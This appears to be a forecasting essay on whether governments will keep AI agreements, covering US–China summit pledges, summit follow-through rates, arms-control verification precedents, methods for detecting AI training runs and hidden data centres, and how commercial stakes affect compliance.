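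All three claims that both governments put in writing come from Washington. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses "minimum" instead of "joint". The official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes the sentence about human control to Xi alone and does not mention guardrails or military decisions.

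Bessent's account of the military agreement also varies within a single interview. AsiaOne quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a commander ordered an attack and a drone then chose its own targets, that might break the first version but would comply with the second. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

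It is therefore not yet worth forecasting whether the United States and China will comply with their agreement on military AI. A better question is whether both governments will publish the same commitment by a given date. The Lima statement would have met that test, but the Shenzhen claim has not.

### What has happened since September

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that officials had already held a first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That explains why both governments referred to a "next" exchange or meeting in November.

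On 8 October a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In a speech on 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release. A week later EconoTimes still described the talks as due.

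In its account of the summit, Xinhua reported neither a session of officials nor the opening of the channel. A session could still have taken place before the end of November, so whether the deadline was met is best left unresolved until the governments confirm a date. The leaders' conversation would not count under the criterion suggested earlier for the dialogue.

The November session is the first dated test of the arrangement. Based on the record of earlier talks, the dialogue had a 40% chance of still meeting in 2029. Suppose that 90% of lasting dialogues hold their first scheduled follow-up on time, and that 50% of dialogues that later lapse also do so. These percentages are guesses, although the cyber working group and the cybercrime dialogue both met more than once before they failed. A confirmed November session would raise the 40% to 0.4 × 0.9 ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about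 55%, and a missed one would lower it to about 12%.

Holding an AI session alongside trade talks needs little extra organisation, because trade officials from the two countries meet often. But the AI talks could stop if the trade talks break down, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. In September Thorbecke argued that talks on AI safety should be insulated from the economic contest, but the two governments began by linking them to trade.

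The Board of Trade, which the two countries agreed to set up after the May summit, suggests how long a new US–China body takes to start work. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) cites a White House statement that the board began operating in the week of the September summit. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry dates the board's first meeting to 13 November. By the Chinese date, the board took six months to start. If the incident channel took as long, it would open in late March 2027. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to treat a channel that is still closed in January as a failure. Trump and Xi also expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when officials could make another announcement.

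### The follow-through rate

Of the eight dated promises in the first table, governments kept five (63%) under the strict definition and six (75%) under the lenient one. The lenient rate is close to the roughly 70% that the G20 Research Group finds for summit promises in general.

Eight cases support only a very rough estimate. The standard error of the strict rate is about 17 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 91%. The cases are also not independent, since five of them come from the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Adding the US–China session would raise the strict rate to 67% if it took place in November and lower it to 56% if it did not.

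The average also hides a difference between two kinds of promise.

| Kind of promise | Cases | Kept, strict | Kept, lenient | Lenient rate with Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a meeting, write a document or start setting up a body | 6 | 5 | 6 | 88% |
| Prepare a limit on AI | 2 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

Even the two failed promises in the bottom row were only to do preparatory work on limits. None of the accords in either table set a date by which a state had to stop doing something with AI, so the record has no case of a state keeping or breaking the kind of promise the training treaty would require.

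For a summit declaration, a forecaster could start at about 85% for a clause promising a report or another meeting, and at about 25% for a clause promising agreed limits by a certain date. The 25% depends almost entirely on Laplace's rule, and one success would raise it to 40%.

### Why meetings and reports arrive more often than limits

A single government can often deliver a meeting or a report. Britain staffed the scientific report and did not need China's consent to publish it. Shared thresholds required dozens of governments to agree on a definition, and one objection can block agreement in a group that works by consensus, like the one on autonomous weapons.

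Meetings and reports also don't restrict a government's own companies or armed forces. A host gains prestige from a summit and would be embarrassed to cancel it, but a government that delays an agreement on thresholds can say the science is not ready.

Part of the difference arises because officials tend to announce dates for things they have already begun to organise. The United States announced the San Francisco meeting of the AI safety institutes only two months beforehand, so by then it was unlikely to fail. Officials who doubt they can deliver something leave the date out, so their promises are not included in counts like this one. The 88% therefore applies to promises that already have a date and a host, and would be too high for a vague promise to set something up eventually.

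The comparison may understate restraint, because states may be restraining themselves in ways that nobody can see. For example, the United States and China may well be honoring their promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. But that promise requires little of them, so it is a poor guide to how they would treat a limit that either of them disliked.

An institution's purpose may also change after states create it. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the international network dropped "safety" from its name at the end of the year. All three count as survivors under a rule that accepts successors, so a forecaster who cares about safety testing would need to check separately whether they still test models for dangerous capabilities.

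### The Manchester Compact as a coming test

The UK will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The compact is still only a proposal, so the rates above do not apply until governments adopt a text. The United States and China, both G20 members, endorsed the broad New Delhi declaration in February 2026 but stayed out of the more specific REAIM text that month, which suggests that a general compact has a much better chance than a detailed one. Forecasters should also specify who has to agree, because "Will the G20 adopt the compact?" could resolve as yes without American support. G20 leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg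 in 2025 while the United States boycotted the summit.

A forecaster could ask three separate questions about the end of 2027: whether the United States and China both endorse a compact, whether it contains at least one dated deliverable, and whether it sets any limit on what states or companies may do with AI. If the compact promises a first report on AI incidents by a stated month, the 85% would be a fair starting rate for that report. If it also promises agreed limits on AI systems that humans cannot control, the forecast for those limits should start at about 25%.

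## Adjusting the rate for weak verification

If the Manchester Compact promised a report by a certain month, anyone could see whether the report appeared, but checking whether a country had stopped training a model would be much harder. The rates for missile treaties come from agreements whose parties could count silos from space. A forecaster who applies those rates to a treaty on AI training has to decide how far to lower them because cheating is harder to see.

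### Two weapons bans, one with inspectors

People who argue that verification matters often compare two treaties. The first, the Biological Weapons Convention, has been in force since 1975. It has no inspectors, and members who suspect a violation can do little more than consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme throughout the convention's first fifteen years. Western governments became suspicious after anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the programme's scale only after Soviet scientists began to defect in 1989. Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of verification and too much reliance on states' own reports.

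The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors visit private plants as well as military sites. They also watched members destroy their declared stockpiles, and the United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 and lost some of its rights as a member. Britain blamed Russia, another member, for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018.

Two cases can't show how much of the difference was due to inspectors. Both treaties had at least one serious violator, so a count based on that measure would treat them as the same. The weapons also differ. As Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. That makes a biological ban hard to verify and easy to break, so the technology could explain both the lack of inspectors and the cheating. Timing matters too, because the Soviet Union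 cheated during the Cold War and the chemical convention took effect after it. There may also have been other biological programmes that nobody exposed.

The INF Treaty offers a slightly better comparison, because its inspections stopped while the treaty continued between the same two countries. American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years to monitor what left it. Inspections ended in May 2001, and the missile that led to the treaty's collapse came later. But the treaty spent 18 of its 31 years without inspections. If inspections had made no difference and a single breach was equally likely in any year, there would still have been a 58% chance of the breach occurring in those 18 years.

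### Why many agreements are never made

Poor verification can also prevent an agreement from being signed. Rivals who fear secret cheating could let each other inspect everything, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that such inspections would also expose military weaknesses.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Ignoring the discount they apply to future gains, a deal can deter cheating if

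[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the cheater can lose if the deal collapses, G is the gain from having the new weapon, and k is the cost of the effort. If λ is 0.1, S is 10, k is 1 and G is 50, the condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 4, so monitors need at least a 33% chance of catching the cheater. If G is 90 instead, they need at least a 78% chance.

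Now suppose that any inspection good enough to catch more than 60% of attempts to cheat would reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal. The rivals can then limit the less valuable weapon but not the more valuable one. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible in the model, however valuable the weapon.

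Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three settings that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without inspections. The naval powers could still limit battleships because spies could verify shipbuilding. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

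The 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban show how close two sides can come on inspections and still not agree. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

This argument mainly lowers the estimated chance that the training treaty will be signed. Daley considers a weaker arrangement, in which the United States and China would only have to declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. Even this arrangement could reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres do national security work. Better analysis tools may not help, because they would also let spies learn more from the compliance data.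 Governments that know this may hand over less data.

Forecasters should not count weak verification twice, once in the chance of signature and again in the chance of compliance. If Washington and Beijing sign, they have probably found some form of monitoring that both accept, so forecasters should lower the chance of compliance after signature by less than they would based on today's technology alone.

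### What the violation record leaves out

Suppose states cheat on 20% of agreements, with or without inspectors. Suppose also that inspectors catch 90% of the cheating, while other governments catch 30% of it where there are no inspectors. The record will then show violations in 18% of agreements with inspectors and 6% of those without, so inspections will appear to cause cheating.

Politics distorts the count further, even in treaties with good inspections. START I barred Russia from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf (2019) write in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that this would normally count as a violation, and that it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. The United States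 chose not to object. The two sides agreed to distinguish the new type from the old one by a red-painted box on the missile's container, and the matter never became a formal compliance dispute.

According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and this reluctance can prolong an agreement that the other side has stopped keeping. But governments also have reasons to publicise violations. The Reagan administration went public about the Krasnoyarsk radar shortly after announcing a missile defence programme that the ABM Treaty did not allow, and Podvig and Woolf note that the accusation helped the administration answer critics of the programme. The number of official accusations therefore depends partly on what the accuser wanted at the time.

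Another problem with comparing verified and unverified agreements is that states demand more verification when they give up more. The INF Treaty abolished a whole category of missiles and START I cut the warheads on long-range missiles and bombers by nearly half, and both provided for inspections. The ABM Treaty, which relied on satellites, restricted a kind of defence that both countries already doubted was worth the money, and the US Senate had nearly voted to stop funding it. A party to a demanding treaty has more to gain by cheating, so verified agreements might show more violations even if inspections deter many.

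This could explain why Andrew Reddie, quoted by Budlong, found a substantial risk of non-compliance both in agreements with no verification and in those with the most stringent inspections. Stringent inspections catch more violations, and states reserve them for the agreements they are most tempted to break, so the finding may not mean that a moderate amount of verification works best.

### Whether unverified agreements last longer

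An agreement that requires little gives its members little reason to leave or to insist on inspections. Unverified agreements could therefore last a long time without showing that verification is unnecessary.

Budlong's master's thesis found that a lack of verification was associated with agreements lasting longer. It used qualitative comparative analysis, which records whether each condition is present in each case and identifies the combinations that accompany an outcome. Of the 29 agreements in force, 17 had no verification. These include two long-lived export control groups, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Zangger Committee, neither of which requires its members to give up a weapon.

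The thesis can't show whether verification shortens an agreement's life, and Budlong does not claim that it does. The method treats a treaty that relies on satellites the same as one with inspectors inside factories, and it does not measure how much each agreement required. The seven short agreements were short only because they were recent, so the data contain almost no failures to explain.

The difference also nearly disappears in a simple count. Judging by Budlong's descriptions of the seven short agreements, three had verification and four did not. That means 9 of the 12 agreements with verification were long (75%), as were 13 of the 17 without it (76%). A forecaster has no reason here to change the training treaty's 90% starting survival rate for weak verification, and should apply the adjustment to compliance instead.

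### What inspectors could check about AI

A treaty on training would need several kinds of check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computing work follows the rules and checking that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. A government that wanted to cheat could target the weakest check, so averaging the detection rates would be a mistake. If monitors would catch 90% of violations at known sites and 40% at hidden ones, the relevant figure is closer to 40%.

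| What the parties would check | Main methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| The number of chips at a declared data centre | Visits, chip counts, cameras | Usable now if governments allow access |
| Undeclared training at a known data centre | Power meters, records of network traffic | Early research, with good results in simulation |
| Whether a reported training run matches what took place | Rerunning parts of it, security features in chips | Needs more development and testing against cheats |
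| Hidden data centres | Satellites, chip sales records, informants, intelligence | Works for most large sites, much less reliable for small or disguised ones |
| Whether a trained model is dangerous | Supervised tests | The science of testing is still immature |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that inspectors could start counting chips immediately but that the vast majority of methods needed years of research. They also noted that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. That access would help with detection but worsen the security problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Baker and colleagues likewise expected that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress.

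Power metering has advanced since then. Large training runs alternate between bursts of calculation and pauses while the chips exchange results, so a data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method for finding that rhythm with a meter outside the operator's control. It caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. Against the best concealment they tested, it still caught at least 87% of runs over a day, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, an operator concealing a run also needed roughly two to four times as much computing power to get the same result.

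These figures come from simulated power data, and other work with a similar pattern of power use can set off the alarm. The meter also has to be attached to a building that inspectors know about. The same limit applies to the system in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which would record the traffic in and out of a data centre and compare it with the declared work.

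### Hidden data centres

Hidden sites are probably the weakest point in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can find most data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because the cooling equipment looks unusual. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling like that of a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

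Chip records are another way to look for hidden sites, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment for producing them. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Tracking new chips from the factory would stop that number from growing, but the treaty would still start with chips whose location nobody could confirm.

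How much this matters depends on the limit in the treaty. If each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity, a hidden site with 10,000 chips performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set strict limits between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. The site would pass the lowest limit in three days and 10^25 in about a month, but would need eight years to reach 10^27. A treaty with a high limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it also prevents fewer training runs.

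The lowest of these limits comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues that resembles the training treaty here. It supplements technical checks with interviews, whistleblower protection and intelligence work. Relying on people has some historical support. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme, an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and investigators found hidden parts of Iraq's programmes after Saddam's son-in-law defected. However, we can't tell from these cases how many programmes had no defectors, and the defections often came years too late. For AI, Daley warns that finding a banned training run after the model has been finished and copied gives information but no warning.

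Some things may remain impossible to verify. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could measure the neutrons from a missile's warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that no comparable measurement can show that an AI system will cause harm. Better algorithms are also hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research itself, but a small team working on an algorithm leaves far less physical evidence than a data centre does.

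Who inspects also matters. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two parties, the parties' own inspectors carried out the inspections 95% of the time. If the training treaty followed that pattern, American and Chinese officials would inspect each other's data centres, the arrangement most likely to raise fears of spying.

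### Lowering the rate for the training treaty

The adjustment needs a starting rate for compliance under good verification. Four events in the six nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow seem to count as serious breaches: the Krasnoyarsk radar, the RS-24, the missile that ended the INF Treaty, and Russia's refusal of inspections under New START. Four breaches in 104 treaty-years is 3.8% per treaty per year, which implies an 82% chance that a treaty goes five years without one. Allowing for undetected breaches, 80% over five years seems a fair starting rate.

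It is convenient to make the adjustment in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An 80% chance of compliance means odds of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. A simple rule is to multiply those odds by the ratio of the new detection probability to the old one:

new odds = old odds × (new detection probability ÷ old detection probability).

A government deciding whether to cheat weighs the gain against the chance of being caught, so it is reasonable to assume that the odds of compliance fall as detection becomes less likely. But nobody has shown that they fall in exact proportion, and a proportional rule fails when the chance of detection is near zero. It would imply that every state breaks an agreement that nobody can verify, yet most members of the Biological Weapons Convention probably comply.

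A reasonable figure for the old detection probability is 90%. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency's modelling standards set a target of about 90% for detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. This is only a rough anchor because, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency adopted its detection goals as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

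The training treaty's detection probability could be from 30% to 85%. The low end suits a strict limit that a disguised site with 10,000 chips could break within weeks. The high end suits a limit of 10^27 operations, which would require about 100,000 chips running for more than nine months. For a middle figure, suppose that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies each have a 25% chance of exposing a hidden project within five years. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75^3, or about 58%, which rounds to 60%.

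| Chance of detecting a breach | Odds of no breach in five years | Chance of no breach | Chance of a breach that someone detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (starting point) | 4.0 | 80% | 18% |
| 85% | 3.8 | 79% | 18% |
| 60% | 2.7 | 73% | 16% |
| 30% | 1.3 | 57% | 13% |

In the last two columns, cheating becomes more likely as verification gets worse, but *known* cheating becomes less likely. A question about whether either government will break the treaty therefore needs a higher probability when verification is weak, though it may need a slightly lower one if it resolves only on a breach that becomes public.

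A forecaster who agrees with Chayes and Chayes that states mostly comply out of habit and interest should make a smaller correction, for example by using the square root of the detection ratio. This gives 77% instead of 73% in the middle case, and 70% instead of 57% in the worst. All these figures assume the treaty is in force, so they leave out the bigger effect of weak verification, which is that the two countries may never sign.

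### The summit declaration and the US–China channel

Most summit promises with a date need no correction because the public can see whether a report appeared, so the 85% estimate for such a clause stands. A promise that governments will test powerful models before release is harder to check, because they may keep the results secret. Starting from the 70% that the G20 Research Group finds for summit promises and assuming a detection rate between 40% and 80%, the same rule gives a range of 51% to 67%. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, because a government has little to gain by secretly skipping a test and would lose little if caught.

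The rate for the US–China dialogue needs no adjustment, because each side can tell whether the other attended the meetings it pledged to hold. The same is true of test messages over the incident channel. The estimate of a 24% chance that both the dialogue and the channel will be in visible use in September 2029 already allows for the possibility that the governments don't announce what they do. The rate would need adjusting if the two countries agreed to report serious AI incidents to each other, because a government could conceal an accident at one of its own laboratories and the other might never find out.

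## Adjusting the rate for civilian uses and commercial stakes

Commercial stakes are another reason, besides weak verification, to lower a rate that comes from missile treaties. Missiles have no civilian market, but the data centres that train frontier models also run products that people pay for. A limit on training would cost companies money, and inspectors checking compliance could learn trade secrets.

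### When military and civilian versions look alike

Almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so a forecaster learns little from the label alone. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe replace it with two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the two versions look like, how states develop and deploy them, and how fast a state could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to be high when the technology is cheap.

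Inspectors have to look closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look reveals many other secrets when integration is high. States can usually cope with either problem alone. A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so the NPT needed inspectors, but nuclear plants are isolated enough that inspectors learn little about a country's other forces. Shipyards are widespread, but a battleship's guns and armour distinguish it from a cargo ship, so the naval powers could limit battleships without inspections. A technology with both problems is in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

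They sorted 24 military technologies into 29 episodes, because some technologies changed category over time.

| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Example | Episodes | With any agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range rockets since 1970 | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships | 16 | 16 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Nuclear technology | 6 | 3 |
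| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Cyber weapons | 5 | 1 |

The one agreement in the bottom row is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Rockets and satellites make the best comparison because the same two superpowers negotiated over both, while military rockets became easier to distinguish from civilian ones and satellites became harder to classify. A proposed missile freeze failed in the 1960s, when Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. A spacecraft that could repair a satellite, however, could also sabotage one. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, although the two governments signed SALT II and the INF Treaty in the same period.

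The table overstates the contrast. Vaynman and Volpe already knew how the negotiations had ended when they classified the technologies, and one narrow treaty in a century was enough to count as an agreement. Victors also imposed three of the 16 agreements in the second row on defeated countries. The counts are good evidence that dual use makes states less likely to sign an agreement, but they do not show whether states comply afterwards.

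### Where chips, training runs and targeting systems fall

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI as a whole to fall into the dead zone, but its parts differ, and much depends on what a rule would forbid.

AI chips are the clearest case, though Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so classifying them takes some guesswork. The same chip can run a chatbot or help plan an air campaign, so a ban on military use would be in the dead zone. A cap on the total number of advanced chips would be more like a limit on warships, because inspectors would only have to tell AI chips from ordinary ones. Lamberth and Scharre point out that several Cold War treaties avoided a similar problem by limiting whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads.

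Daley treats the chip clusters used for frontier training as a case between missile silos and biotechnology. They are large and need a lot of power, but one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so integration is high. Distinguishability is fairly good if the treaty limits every training run above a certain size, but very poor if it limits only military runs.

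Military targeting systems are harder still. Cruise missiles are easy to recognise, and states have agreed to limit them before, but one with AI targeting can look just like one without it. Lamberth and Scharre add that a government could install the forbidden software after the inspectors had left. Vaynman and Volpe suggest in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that such targeting could also blur the line between long-range missiles and small commercial drones. A limit on targeting software therefore belongs in the dead zone, unlike a ban on a whole type of missile.

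The discount for the training treaty should therefore be smaller than Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion about AI implies. But the treaty avoids the dead zone only by restricting civilian training too, so companies would lose money by complying.

### The gain from cheating

A party that weighs only costs and benefits will keep an accord if

G < p × L + V.

A party complies if G, its gain from breaking the accord, is less than pL + V, where p is the chance of being caught, L is the loss if caught, and V is the value of the continued cooperation it would give up by cheating. Suppose p is 60%, the middle figure for the training treaty, L is $100 billion and V is $40 billion. Then pL + V is 0.6 × 100 + 40, or $100 billion. A party that could gain $80 billion would comply, and one that could gain $150 billion would cheat. Even certain detection would not deter the second party, because it would raise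 pL + V only to $140 billion.

This version assumes that a party that cheats loses V even if nobody notices. If the cooperation ends only when the other side finds out, V is also multiplied by p, and the right-hand side falls to 0.6 × 140, or $84 billion.

A forecaster will not know G. If G is equally likely to be anything from zero to $125 billion, the chance that it is below $100 billion is 80%, the same as the starting rate for nuclear treaties. If the top of that range rises by half, to $187.5 billion, the chance falls to 53%. But a bigger industry also has more to lose from sanctions. If L and V rise by half too, the chance returns to 80%, so the size of the AI industry matters less than whether penalties grow in proportion to it.

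Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 illustrates the sums involved. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts revenue for the first nine months of the year at $33.2 billion, 13 times the figure a year earlier. The company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. At the third quarter's rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth slowed in that quarter and the company returned to an operating loss.

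Under a training limit, Anthropic could still earn revenue by selling its existing models and using its computers to run them, but the limit would threaten the growth it needs to pay for its commitments. A government deciding whether to cheat would also consider tax revenue and military advantage, which are much harder to price.

Commercial interests can also favour an agreement. American chemical companies could have lost $600 million a year if the United States had stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Vaynman and Volpe's chapter. By contrast, a treaty on AI training would cost companies in member countries the most.

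AI developers also have commercial reasons to resist disclosure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers. Anthropic had given METR access voluntarily, and would presumably show Chinese inspectors less. Governments also protect commercial secrets. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly because of concerns about proprietary information.

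The US–China dialogue and a summit promise to publish a report need no discount on these grounds, because they place almost no burden on companies. That would change if the incident channel began to require detailed accounts of what went wrong inside a company's models.

### Thresholds that go out of date

A limit on computing power works only as long as dangerous models need more than the limit allows. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 operations because a dangerous ability currently takes 10^27. If better algorithms halve the requirement every nine months, as they did for image recognition between 2012 and 2021, a model with that ability can be trained within the limit after log₂(10) = 3.3 halvings, or about 30 months. If the requirement halves twice as fast, this happens after 15 months.

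A fixed limit gradually loses its effect, so the parties could keep lowering it. To cancel out five years of progress at the slower rate, they would have to cut it about a hundredfold, from 10^26 to 10^24. But compliance would then be harder to verify, because a hidden site with 10,000 chips could reach the limit in three days instead of more than nine months.

A limit of 10^26 already appears loose. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In a forum post, backslashN called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Even so, most of that year's Claude models would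 have been at least a factor of ten below a limit of 10^27, which is much easier to verify.

An agreement could instead limit a measure of the model itself. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it captures improvements in algorithms that a computing limit misses. It does not capture gains from the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could make large gains there without crossing the limit. Daley adds that letting a trained model compute for longer on each question can create new abilities without further training.

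Older agreements had the same weakness. Before the First World War, states banned projectiles that released poison gas, but Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, was technically allowed because the gas came from canisters. The later ban on blinding lasers defines the weapon by its intended purpose rather than its power, and Lamberth and Scharre count it as a success so far. For AI, however, a rule based on purpose would lead back to the dead zone.

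Obsolescence mainly makes a treaty less effective. It could even improve compliance, because companies have less to gain by breaking a limit if they can build what they want within it.

### Reasons to expect more cooperation

The small number of frontier companies makes an agreement easier to reach and police. The threat of losing access to advanced chips raises the penalty L for most countries, though less for China. But Vaynman and Volpe argue in their chapter that AI lacks the chokepoints of some other technologies, and they cite the competitive models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built despite American export controls. As computing requirements fall, more companies and countries will also be able to reach any given level of ability.

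Leaders may want rules that hold back their rivals. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would set standards for military AI and impose stricter conditions on outsiders. They see the NPT as a precedent because the superpowers cooperated on it while keeping their own weapons. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* refers to its chief executive's call for coordinated pacing and says that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. Until a binding limit exists, the company gives up little by supporting coordinated pacing. Daley also warns that a leader who expects a lasting and decisive advantage has no reason to accept monitoring. Vaynman and Volpe's cartel likewise depends on any secret lead being short and bringing limited gains.

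Shared fear of accidents would raise V. In the example above, raising V from $40 billion to $100 billion would lift the right-hand side to $160 billion, enough to deter the party that could gain $150 billion. This incentive does not depend entirely on detection, because a government that secretly trains a dangerous model is exposed to the accident too. It disappears if each government thinks only the other's laboratories are careless. Laboratories rarely share pretraining loss figures, so there is some evidence that the companies are worried in OpenAI's publication of its figures on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic's response with its own 12 days later. But both companies are American, and neither gave up a training run by publishing.

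### How far to move the rate

As with verification, a forecaster can make these adjustments by multiplying the odds. The directions below have some support, but the sizes are guesses.

| Factor | Odds of signature | Odds of compliance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses hard to separate | × 0.5 | No change | Moderate: 29 historical episodes, classified with hindsight |
| Large commercial gains | × 0.5 | × 0.5 | Weak: company accounts and a simple model |
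| Better algorithms under a fixed limit | No change | No change, or slightly up | Good for the loss of effect, weak for compliance |
| Few leading companies, concentrated chip supply | × 1.25 | × 1.25 | Moderate, but disputed for China |
| Leaders gain from binding rivals | × 1.25 | No change | Weak: the NPT and company statements |
| Shared fear of accidents | × 1.25 | × 1.25 | Weak: mostly statements |

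The forecast does not adjust the odds of compliance for dual use because the verification adjustment already covers the difficulty of detecting a breach. It halves the odds for commercial gains as a compromise between two examples, one in which penalties kept pace with the gains and one in which they did not.

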